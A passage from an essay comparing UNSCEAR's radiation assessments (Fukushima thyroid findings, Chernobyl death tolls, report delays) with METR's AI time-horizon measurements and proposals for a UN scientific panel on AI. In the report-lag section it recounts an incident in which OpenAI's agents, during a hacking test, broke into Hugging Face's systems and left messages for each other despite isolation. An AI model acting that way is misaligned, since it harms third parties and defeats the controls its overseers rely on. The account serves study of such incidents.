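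In June 2019 the Committee approved an annex on lung cancer from radon, partly to clarify how to calculate these doses. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 13th meeting* (2020) records how delegates responded in October 2019. Argentina's delegate said the findings refuted several erroneous ideas then under discussion, and urged the organisations that set standards with the IAEA to take note of the Committee's position on the conversion factor. India's delegate said the work could help with guidelines being developed to protect uranium miners.

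These statements show where delegates expected the finding to have an effect. They don't show that anyone changed a standard because of it. Delegates tend to be polite about UNSCEAR, but two from other countries in the same debate described specific uses of its work, including in national rules. Pakistan's delegate said his government based its national regulations on UNSCEAR's reports and IAEA standards. Ukraine's delegate said UNSCEAR had contributed to national laws and that Ukrainians widely used its reports to assess long-term cancer risk after Chernobyl.

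Officials can also take up a finding quickly when they need it. The *Overview of the Report by the United Nations Scientific Committee* from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare is dated 21 April 2014, 19 days after UNSCEAR published its first full report on Fukushima.

### Where specialist influence runs out

This route works best when an official has both a duty to read the annex and the power to act on it. A uranium mine has a regulator, but people also breathe radon at home, where they may have to arrange a test themselves. In 2024 the Committee confirmed that natural sources contribute most to the world's average radiation dose, and that radon and similar gases are a major part of this (UN Information Service, 2024). Householders who have never heard of the risk have no reason to test for it, and UNSCEAR's annex will not replace a health ministry campaign to inform them.

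The Committee also cannot present neglected options to governments, because its mandate excludes policy advice. It cannot, for example, compare the cost of ventilating houses with the number of lung cancers that ventilation would prevent. The IPCC can at least set out such options for negotiators. For radiation, somebody else has to do it, and a government that prefers not to act will face little public pressure.

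Some governments wanted UNSCEAR to be more visible for reasons like these. In the 2019 debate, the delegate from Belarus, which Chernobyl had contaminated heavily, asked the Committee to play a visible role in cooperation after the disaster and to make the public more aware of its results. India's delegate hoped that a better understanding of radiation would dispel "unfounded fears" behind opposition to nuclear power. Trying to dispel those fears could weaken public trust in the Committee, because opponents of nuclear power may see reassurance as promotion.

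### What UNSCEAR concluded about Fukushima

UNSCEAR published its first full report on the Fukushima accident in April 2014, as part of its 2013 report. The Committee expected no discernible change in future rates of cancer or hereditary disease, and no increase in birth defects. The UN Information Service's *Increase in Cancer Unlikely following Fukushima Exposure* added that the risk of thyroid cancer could theoretically rise among the most exposed children. Scientific American's *Fukushima Meltdown Unlikely to Lead to Large Number of Cancers* reported that the Committee attributed the low expected impact largely to prompt protective action by the Japanese authorities.

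The second report, released in advance in March 2021 and in final form a year later, came to much the same conclusion with better data. It put public doses at or below the earlier estimates, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Gillian Hirth, then the Committee's chair, said that no documented harm to residents' health could be directly attributed to radiation from the accident. The Committee noted more cardiovascular and metabolic illness among evacuees, but thought the social and lifestyle changes of evacuation were probably the cause.

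The finding on thyroid cancer was the hardest to explain to the public. Fukushima Prefecture offered ultrasound examinations to people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. Doctors screened about 300,000 of them and had found about 300 confirmed or suspected cancers by 2022. UNSCEAR concluded that the excess came from highly sensitive screening, which finds small tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed, and did not appear to come from radiation.

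The Committee used "discernible" as a technical term for an increase large enough to stand out from the normal variation in a disease. It stated explicitly that "no discernible increase" did not mean an absence of risk. It inferred that radiation might cause about 16 to 50 cases of thyroid cancer, depending on the model, among girls who were under about five or not yet born at the time of the accident. It also calculated that an excess of 50 cases or fewer would be undetectable.

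**An illustration with invented numbers.** Suppose 900 women in an exposed group would develop thyroid cancer without any extra radiation. Chance makes such a count vary, with a standard deviation of

√900 = 30

The total will therefore fall between 840 and 960 about 95 per cent of the time. If radiation causes another 50 cases, the expected total is 950, which is still within that range. Radiation would have to cause about 85 extra cases for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting them, a probability that statisticians call power. With only 50 extra cases, those women would still be ill because of the accident, but the statistics probably would not reveal it.

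### Objections to the delegates and their data

Physicians' groups, including International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors, objected even before the first full report came out. PSR, IPPNW and MedAct's *Annotated critique of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2013) responded to the summary that UNSCEAR had sent to the General Assembly. In June 2014, 19 of IPPNW's national affiliates published a longer critique, arguing that UNSCEAR's delegates came from nuclear states with vested interests, that its data came mainly from the nuclear industry, and that questionable assumptions had led it to underestimate the harm (IPPNW, 2014). Mariotte (2014), in *UNSCEAR underestimated Fukushima effects*, reproduced the physicians' wider claim that independent research and the right to health were at stake.

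That October, Human Rights Now (2014), a Japanese campaigning organisation, joined other groups in asking the Fourth Committee to examine UNSCEAR's conclusions critically, along with evidence they said UNSCEAR had left out. They were asking diplomats to scrutinise a scientific text that UNSCEAR had already approved. UNSCEAR's procedure is designed to keep diplomats out of that task, which is one reason rival governments can accept it, but it also leaves critics with no obvious place to complain.

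The charge of vested interest is partly fair, because governments choose the delegates and several of those governments have nuclear weapons, nuclear power stations or both. Still, Hirth came from Australia, which has neither, and a delegate's nationality is not evidence that a particular dose estimate is wrong. UNSCEAR (2022) said that all the scientists who worked on the second report had to declare conflicts of interest, and that member states, observer states and international organisations had reviewed it. These safeguards deal with individual interests better than with national ones, and the physicians complained about both the delegates and the states that sent them.

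Japan also contributed substantially to UNSCEAR's trust fund, and in 2019 Hirth acknowledged this as support for producing the second report. Nothing suggests that the money changed a finding, but a sceptical resident could reasonably have objected that the government which had managed the accident was helping to pay for an assessment of its consequences.

Closed meetings make such doubts harder to settle. UNSCEAR described its June 2025 session as a "closed meeting" with registration by invitation. Critics can read an annex once the Committee publishes it, but they cannot see which delegation argued for which wording. Ferejohn warned that closed expert sessions could breed this kind of suspicion. The Fukushima dispute gives his warning some support but does not prove it, because the physicians objected to the delegates' interests, the data and the assumptions, and they could have raised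 all three objections even if the meetings had been public.

### How "not discernible" became "no effect"

Hamaoka, of the business faculty at Keio University in Tokyo, argues in *The novel terminology 'discernible' undiscerned Conclusions* that UNSCEAR defined "discernible" in its report but not in its press releases or its briefings in Japan. Readers could therefore take "not discernible" to mean that there was no risk.

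Some journalists left out the qualifier "discernible" when they reported UNSCEAR's findings on Fukushima. DW's *UN experts find 'no harmful effects' from Fukushima* (2021) reported that radiation had not increased the risk of cancer beyond normal. Hamaoka cites a Fukushima television station that reported in July 2022 that there were no health effects from radiation exposure. The mistake was avoidable, since Reuters' *Fukushima radiation unlikely to raise cancer rates, U.N. experts say* kept "discernibly" in its opening sentence. But the UN itself had left the qualifier out of the headline on its 2014 press release.

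This is a clear drawback of writing mainly for specialists. A regulator would find the definition in the annex and know how to use it, but a parent would probably see only the headline. The misunderstanding could also affect health care. Hamaoka argues that a risk too small to detect calls for better examinations and medical preparation, whereas people who believe there is no risk may see no need for either.

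More publicity alone would not have solved this. The IPCC's 1.5°C report got far more publicity, and the public was still left believing in a misleading 12-year deadline. UNSCEAR needed to add one sentence to its press releases, saying that the accident might cause some cancers but probably too few to show up in the statistics.

### The dispute over thyroid screening

Hamaoka also disputes UNSCEAR's two reasons for attributing the thyroid cancers to screening. The first was that Chernobyl had caused a large excess among children under five, but there was no such excess after Fukushima. The second was that doctors found the Fukushima cancers within one to three years, whereas after Chernobyl the cancers began to appear after four or five.

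The objection to the second reason is persuasive. Large-scale ultrasound screening began four or five years after the Chernobyl accident, but within about six months of the Fukushima accident. Doctors can't find small early cancers until they look for them, so the later start at Chernobyl could explain at least part of the difference. UNSCEAR had acknowledged in an earlier report that wider use of ultrasound might explain some of the increase in Chernobyl cases.

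His objection to the first reason is weaker. Later rounds of screening in Fukushima did find 16 cancers among people who had been under five, but those cases alone do not show an excess. He also argues that the Chernobyl pattern reflects who was screened, because about 70 per cent of the 18,267 people examined in a project in Belarus between 1991 and 1996 had been under five at the time of the accident. But his own table shows that this group also had a higher rate of cancer, with 30 cases among 12,919 children (0.23 per cent), compared with 7 among the 5,348 who had been five to nine (0.13 per cent). With so few cases the gap could be due to chance, but the age mix of the participants does not explain it.

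The Committee's case also rests on dose. It judged that most people in Fukushima had received little radiation, while many children near Chernobyl had drunk milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. Critics answered that it had too little data from the first days of the Fukushima accident. According to Jiji Press, Mikhail Balonov, a main author of the report, replied at a press conference in July 2022 that radiation does not affect health immediately. This does not really answer the objection, because radioactive iodine loses half its activity about every eight days, so early measurements matter for estimating the dose, however long a cancer takes to develop. Jiji may have shortened his answer, and he also said that monitoring should continue.

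Hamaoka's remaining complaint concerns other solid cancers, meaning those that form tumours. The Committee concluded that exposure had been too low to expect a distinctive increase. However, a calculation in an electronic attachment to the report put the study's statistical power at 80 per cent for girls exposed at age ten to the average dose for the municipality concerned. The attachment therefore states that "one might potentially see" an excess in this group, with several caveats that Hamaoka finds unconvincing. The caveats may justify the Committee's conclusion, but the exception was important enough to mention alongside it.

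Hamaoka's paper shows that the Committee communicated poorly and that some of its reasoning was weak, but it does not show that radiation caused the cancers. It is therefore not a clear case of an outsider finding a serious error that specialist readers missed. It does show that someone from outside radiation science can read an annex closely enough to ask useful questions. At a meeting in Tokyo, Hamaoka asked the Committee's team whether it expected 16 to 50 extra cases that it could not identify. By his account, Balonov answered only that it was difficult to determine the significance level.

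### The Chernobyl death toll

Disagreement over deaths from Chernobyl has similar causes. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, made up of eight UN organisations, including UNSCEAR, and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, estimated that up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people might eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation. Another estimate adds about 5,000 deaths among some 6 million people in contaminated areas. Most of the difference between 4,000 and 9,000 comes from counting different groups of people, but a reader who sees the two figures in separate articles might suspect a cover-up.

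Both figures come from models that depend on assumptions about the effects of small doses. Apart from thyroid cancer, researchers had not demonstrated a significant rise in cancer in the wider population. Some governments want UNSCEAR to distinguish clearly between effects that scientists can attribute to radiation and risks that they only infer, as Argentina's delegate asked it to do in 2019. The distinction is scientifically valid, but it can seem evasive to someone who wants to know how many people will die.

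The Forum sought publicity, promising "the true scale of the accident" in the press release that announced its findings, and there was still confusion about the death toll. But it also found that people who had moved away after the accident remained anxious, partly because they lacked credible information. It considered exaggerated fear a greater danger to them than the long-term effects of radiation. If that is right, poor public communication about radiation can itself damage health.

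### UNSCEAR's turn to outreach

In 2019 the Committee approved a public information and outreach strategy for 2020–2024, partly to complement its plans for the second Fukushima report. The secretariat published its first newsletter in February 2020 and began translating more of the website into the UN's six official languages. The Committee also planned public summaries of its evaluations of second cancers and of radiation and cancer more generally. The plain-language booklet came out in Italian, its sixteenth language, in 2024, but its text still dated from 2016.

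The pandemic delayed the most important part of the plan, and the team reached Japan in July 2022, sixteen months after the advance release. Over four days it met officials, journalists, students, scientists and residents, and held a public forum in the city of Iwaki. *UNSCEARに要望書を提出しました* (2022), by the Ajisai no Kai, a support group for people with thyroid cancer, records that the group handed over a petition during the visit asking the Committee to face the realities of childhood thyroid cancer in Fukushima and of the patients who have it. The visit let these people address the authors, but only after the Committee had approved the text.

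This outreach was hard to sustain. The UN Information Service's *Press Releases UNSCEAR* lists four releases for 2022, then one each for 2023 and 2024. Money was part of the problem. Governments encouraged the Committee to reach the public, but Hirth told delegates in 2019 that voluntary contributions had financed the vast majority of outreach.

In 2024 the Committee endorsed a strategy for 2025–2029. Its intended audiences include the general public and the media, but its main elements are strengthening links with policymakers, increasing contact with scientific, diplomatic, academic and professional communities, and involving young professionals. The Committee still seems to regard people near its own field as its main audience.

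Speaking to a wider public may also make it harder to avoid giving advice. When the Committee approved its evaluation of second cancers in 2024, its chair, Sarah Baatout, said that the risk was very low and that it was "crucial for cancer patients not to hesitate" over radiotherapy. Her message was sensible, since patients frightened by the report might refuse treatment that could save their lives. But she was giving advice as well as estimating a risk, and similar remarks about nuclear power would be far more controversial.

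This suggests that UNSCEAR made outreach a priority for Fukushima because it found its usual readership inadequate there. It does not show that the Committee regretted its low profile in general. The Committee kept its sessions closed, and its outreach may partly have been a response to the General Assembly, which had long encouraged it to publicise its findings.

It is unclear whether the outreach improved understanding or trust. In its 2020 note to the General Assembly, UNSCEAR said that people frequently downloaded its reports, especially those on Chernobyl and Fukushima. Downloads show interest, but not whether readers understood or trusted what they read. *Toward Improved Communication and Engagement with Publics* describes a study group of Japanese radiation specialists that analysed the information experts and government had given residents after the Fukushima accident and set out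 to develop ways of evaluating it.

Researchers could have used the Iwaki forum to test whether such meetings improve understanding and trust. Before and after it, they could have asked residents whether "no discernible increase" meant that nobody would get cancer, and whether they trusted UNSCEAR. They could have asked the same questions in a similar town that the team did not visit. If understanding had improved but trust had not, the Committee would have learned that a clearer explanation was not enough and it also needed to address who its delegates were and how they reached their conclusions.

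## How far reports lag behind their subject

Clearer explanations are of little use if the findings behind them are out of date. Every assessment describes evidence that is older than the report, and readers often keep using the report for years. The report lag is the time between the latest evidence a report uses and when a reader relies on it. For UNSCEAR, this lag is often several years, and a lag that long would be far more serious for a body assessing AI.

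### UNSCEAR's late evaluations

OIOS compared four UNSCEAR evaluations with their target dates. By 31 March 2026 the Committee had approved all four, each of them one or two years late, but two were still unpublished.

| Evaluation | Target | Approved | Published | Delay up to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second cancers after radiotherapy | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2 years |
| Public exposure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 1 year |
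| Studies of radiation and cancer | 2023 | 2025 | Not by March 2026 | 2 years |
| Circulatory disease | 2023 | 2025 | Not by March 2026 | 2 years |

These delays don't include the wait for publication, which added 19 months for the evaluation of second cancers, so specialists who needed the full text got it about three years after the original target.

UNSCEAR's secretariat told OIOS that the delays occurred because the Committee supplied material late, the experts needed longer to analyse complex data, and the secretariat was short of staff. Only the extra analysis is likely to have made the reports more accurate. The workload is also growing because there is more literature to cover and UNSCEAR's methods have become more formal, as it told the General Assembly in 2024.

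The evaluation of circulatory disease shows how the lag builds up. The experts reviewed literature published up to 2023, and the Committee approved the text in 2025. By March 2026 the newest studies in the review were more than two years old, and outside readers still did not have the annex.

### A higher dose without more radiation

UNSCEAR's evaluation of public exposure used data from 2007 to 2022, according to the UN Information Service. For the evaluation, 61 countries submitted figures and 57 experts from 20 countries analysed them. When the annex came out in 2025, its newest data were about three years old. The Committee's previous evaluation of public exposure was in a report dated 2008.

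The new evaluation put the average dose from natural sources at 3.0 millisieverts (mSv) per person per year, a quarter more than the earlier figure of 2.4. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the different harm done by different kinds of radiation. Radon and a related gas, thoron, contribute about 1.8 mSv, radioactive material in food and drink 0.5, rocks and soil 0.4, and cosmic rays 0.3.

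*Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), from Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, attributes the increase to more data and better calculation methods. UNSCEAR is slightly more careful and says the new figure does not necessarily reflect a real change in exposure. Its radon estimates now cover more than 60 per cent of the world's population, up from less than 40 per cent. The Committee used the same factors as in earlier reports to convert radon levels into doses, so the rise did not come from a change in those factors.

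The old estimate was therefore probably too low when UNSCEAR first published it. A quicker report using the same measurements would have repeated the error, and waiting allowed more countries to contribute. Waiting also did little harm, because the uranium and thorium in rocks decay over billions of years, so natural radiation hardly changes in a decade. Regulators also have national figures. Australia's average is about 1.7 mSv, so a regulator there could not have relied on either world average.

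Other parts of the subject, such as the world's mix of power stations, change faster. UNSCEAR updated its estimates of public exposure from nuclear power but not from coal, gas, wind and other ways of generating electricity. Its comparison of these technologies still uses the amount of electricity each produced in 2010, when coal caused the largest total dose. The mix has changed since then, so that ranking may no longer hold.

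The situation after a nuclear accident changes even faster. Only about a thousandth of the radioactive iodine is left after eighty days. UNSCEAR's first full report on Fukushima appeared three years after the accident, far too late to help anyone decide whether to evacuate or whether local milk was safe. UNSCEAR can work slowly partly because other organisations handle such urgent decisions.

### How much can change during the lag

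Suppose that something doubles every *d* months and that a reader relies on evidence *L* months old. During the lag, it has grown by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

A quantity that doubles every ten years grows by only about 15 per cent during a two-year lag. Natural radiation barely changes, so the levels in a report stay close to current ones however late the report is.

AI is changing much faster, by one widely used measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) can complete, measured by how long each task takes a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling every four months. At that rate, if the best agents could handle one-hour tasks when a report assessed them, they could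 handle eight-hour tasks after a 12-month lag and 64-hour tasks after a 24-month lag.

The doubling time is uncertain. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum article about the measure, gives METR's older estimate as seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, based on an account in The Information, that the latest estimate in November 2026 was about 3.6 months.

| Report lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
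|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 102 |
| 36 months | 35 | 512 | 1,024 |

It hardly matters which doubling time is right when a report lags by six weeks, but over three years the possible growth factors run from 35 to more than 1,000. Readers of a very late report therefore know it is out of date but have little idea by how much, so they cannot correct for its age.

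### What METR measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation produces these figures. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

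METR fits a curve to the results that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the time a person needs, *t*. The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. METR calls *h* the 50 per cent time horizon.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task would take a capable newcomer, not someone who already knows the project. Agents usually finish much faster than people. An agent with that horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. Its success also varies among tasks of similar length. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

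Estimates for recent models are very uncertain. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 15 months, so the uncertainty about this one model was larger than the effect of a year's lag. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so it was hard to tell how much more it could do. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

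Changing the tasks also changes the trend. In January, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks that lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 per cent. Measured progress became faster although the models had not changed, much as UNSCEAR's dose estimate rose without any increase in radiation.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. They did much worse on tasks whose answers a computer could not check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America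 reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why the trend is a poor forecast

Agents manage much shorter tasks in everyday research than METR's chart suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside two AI developers to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes for Google and, after some adjustments in the agents' favour, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's measure are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap may arise because an expert in a particular field can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Even a tenfold difference would leave the extrapolations three or four times too high.

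Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to an agent, but it doesn't make an old report safe to rely on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of such tasks OpenAI's agents finished without help rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, with task length measured by how long a person would take. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Someone relying on the March figures in October would have underestimated the agents' success rates by at least half, even on this less flattering measure.

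Future growth could be slower or faster. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, took up a large share of spending on computing. The November update showed no sign of a slowdown, though the predicted period has another year left.

Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had recently been improving nearly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

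A change of this size greatly affects the result, because halving the doubling time squares the factor. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a 12-month lag would mean a factor of 64 instead of 8. The formula is therefore best for working out how far an existing report has fallen behind. It can forecast next year's systems only if the doubling time stays the same, and so far it hasn't.

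### Whether quiet bodies have to be slow

UNSCEAR has sometimes worked faster than it does now. It produced its first major report in 1958, less than three years after the General Assembly created it. After Fukushima, it published interim findings before its full report in 2014 and updates before its second report in 2021. The second report largely confirmed the first, so reporting early does not seem to have caused a serious mistake.

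These examples show that UNSCEAR can work faster, but both come from times when the public was worried about radiation. There is less pressure on quieter subjects. In the 2024 debate, Iraq's delegate asked the Committee to reflect the latest developments in its reports, according to the United Nations. But India's delegate was content with a report on public exposure whose newest data were already about two years old. Without a public outcry or a treaty deadline, a committee may easily let a target date slip.

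But a highly visible body can be slow too. Even with a treaty conference waiting for it, the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C took roughly three years, about as long as UNSCEAR's first report and its first full report on Fukushima. Three years would be far too slow for an account of what AI systems can do, so neither body's timetable would suit that task.

METR's investigation of an attack in July 2026 was much faster. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered events up to 13 July and came out on 26 August, about six weeks later. OpenAI released its own findings the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

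The investigators did most of this work out of public view, and even in six weeks they had some time to correct mistakes. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. They had planned only two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data in private drafts. On the last visit they found that a label they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent.

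The speed had drawbacks. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their data missed a small part of the activity. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

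METR's investigation was also much easier to do quickly than an UNSCEAR evaluation. Three people studied one incident at one company, which gave them the records. They did not have to weigh a whole body of research, as a scientific assessment does, or get 31 governments to approve the text. Their report therefore shows that careful private work can be fast, but not that an intergovernmental committee could work as quickly.

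UNSCEAR could save time without seeking publicity or reducing its scientific checks. The plenary normally meets once a year, so a draft that misses one session may have to wait twelve months for the next. An extra online session could shorten that wait. The Committee could also publish sooner after approval, when only agreed changes remain. If AI capabilities doubled every four months, a 19-month wait like the one for the evaluation of second cancers would alone leave a report on them out of date by a factor of about 27.

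### Which answers about AI last

Slow assessment suits some questions about AI much better than others. What the best systems can do changes within months, as METR's and OpenAI's figures show, and a list of known incidents goes out of date when the next one happens. But an accurate explanation of a past incident remains true. In the Hugging Face case, agents that should have been isolated left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Knowing this will still help people design tests after developers have replaced the models involved.

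Definitions stay useful for longer than measurements. METR defined its time horizon in March 2025, and over the next 14 months it added new models to its results in 15 updates without changing the basic method. Someone who learned in 2025 what a 50 per cent horizon means could still interpret the figures for 2026. A slow body could usefully settle what such terms mean, how to check human completion times and how to report uncertainty.

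Methods of measurement also become outdated, though more slowly. METR kept its definition, but its original tasks became too easy for the best models, and the new tasks changed the estimated trend. An assessment that recommended particular tests might be out of date within a year or two, but advice on how to tell when a test has become too easy would probably last longer.

Well-supported findings about cause and effect can also last. A good randomised trial might show that a particular AI tool made programmers 20 per cent faster. That would remain true of the tool and the people in the trial, even if the tool's successor might have a different effect. Findings about how people respond to AI may apply more widely, because people change more slowly than software.

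Other causal questions are still open. METR estimated that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam describes, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had considered most useful, according to Infobae. A slower assessment with access to data from several companies could compare these explanations. Its findings would still matter after newer models had replaced those it studied, because they would help governments judge whether AI is speeding up its own development.

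## How AI assessment bodies divide fast public reporting from slower technical work

If some findings about AI go out of date within months and others last for years, different bodies could produce them. Several researchers have proposed dividing the work this way, arguing that no single body can be fast, rigorous, widely accepted and influential at once because these aims conflict.

### Two reports instead of one

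The fullest version of this argument is in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (2024), which came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues first consider what a report should cover. A report on only the risks of the most advanced systems would frustrate governments, including China's and France's, that worry more about missing out on the technology. A broader report might win them over, but it would take longer and give everyone more to disagree about.

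Choosing sources is equally difficult, because peer-reviewed research is more reliable but much of the newest evidence is in unreviewed papers or belongs to companies that keep it private. Governments tend to accept a report more readily if they helped write it, but their involvement slows the work and may soften the conclusions.

Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce one every few years, covering a wide range of AI's risks and benefits, with governments as deeply involved as they are in the IPCC. A separate body would report at least once a year, only on the risks of advanced AI. Independent scientists would control its text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The UN could draw on the yearly report but should not rely on it alone, because some governments might feel excluded and reject the result.

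The yearly report would skip government approval to allow faster publication and some speculation. For example, it could include forecasts, which governments would probably fight over if they had to agree on the wording.

They considered UNSCEAR as one model but thought it would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable, the Committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards, and it has only 31 member states. They also wrote that governments review UNSCEAR's drafts but do not approve them. This understates the role of states, because government-chosen delegations approve every annex. They still thought the UN could use something like the UNSCEAR model if it had to run the independent report itself.

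Finding another host was difficult. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has long produced yearly technical reports, but its 38 members are mostly rich countries, and China would be unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from many countries, has fewer political ties but often raises money project by project. A network of government AI institutes had the technical knowledge but too few members.

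### A council of states beside an expert committee

Robert Trager, a core contributor to the Carnegie paper, later helped design a single UN panel that would divide the work internally. The plan, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), was published in April 2025, while governments were still negotiating what the panel should be.

Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 specialists, would publish a report or an update every six months. Their subjects would be AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its use in economic development. They could also write quicker reports on urgent topics and release drafts as soon as the group had approved them. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to industry or government would combine this work into an annual report.

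A council of 40 states would then vote on the annual report. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and any state that disagreed could add a footnote. A single government can delay a sentence in the IPCC, but on this council it would need 26 allies to change one, assuming all 40 states voted.

But approving the whole report would also take a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could block it. The eight governments that wanted the IPCC to publish two of its reports in 2029 would need only six more to block it. Blocking the report would achieve less than it would in the IPCC, because the working groups' reports would already be public.

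### How much say governments should have

All these authors want experts to draft the report, but they disagree about whether governments should help write it, vote on it at the end, or stay out of it.

Pouget and colleagues think the UN should involve governments throughout its own report, because working towards an agreed text builds relationships that officials can use in other negotiations. Morse and colleagues would involve governments mainly at the end, so that they cannot hold up the working groups. Velasco and colleagues approve of keeping the UN panel's experts entirely separate from policymaking. However, Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat, so she has an interest in defending the panel's design.

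Velasco and colleagues also suggest that a single panel could respond faster by publishing short evaluations of particular questions alongside its comprehensive reviews. UNEP's International Resource Panel already works in a similar way, publishing global assessments and narrower reports on timetables that range from less than a year to four years.

Governments also disagreed about their own role. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

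This supports Pouget and colleagues' view that many governments want to take part in an assessment before they rely on it. It also shows the weakness of their plan, since the richer countries would probably have resisted an IPCC-style report on AI. UNSCEAR's delegates are a compromise between these positions, because they are scientists sent by their governments.

### The panel that the UN created

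The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, when it adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The resolution does not provide for a council of states. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they can publish thematic briefs on narrower subjects.

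The Secretary-General recommends the panel's members and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

The UN did not follow Carnegie's advice. Independent experts write its annual report, which covers a very broad subject, whereas Pouget and colleagues had wanted annual reports to stay narrow and broader reports to take longer. They had warned that a single UN process with too many aims could fall short on all of them.

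The resolution separates science from politics instead. It created a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its report to governments, companies and other groups. In connection with the second meeting, in 2027, governments will try to agree on priorities for international cooperation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, defended this arrangement at the launch of the first report. Recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, he said, according to a United Nations transcript.

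The co-chairs are far better known than anyone who has led UNSCEAR. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour. Maria Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

IPCC member governments set the rules for choosing authors, reviewing drafts and handling conflicts of interest, but the General Assembly could not agree on detailed rules for the AI panel, so its members have to write most of their own. Oweke considers this a test of their credibility, especially because four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure would not stop an employee from judging an employer too leniently.

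### The vote on its members

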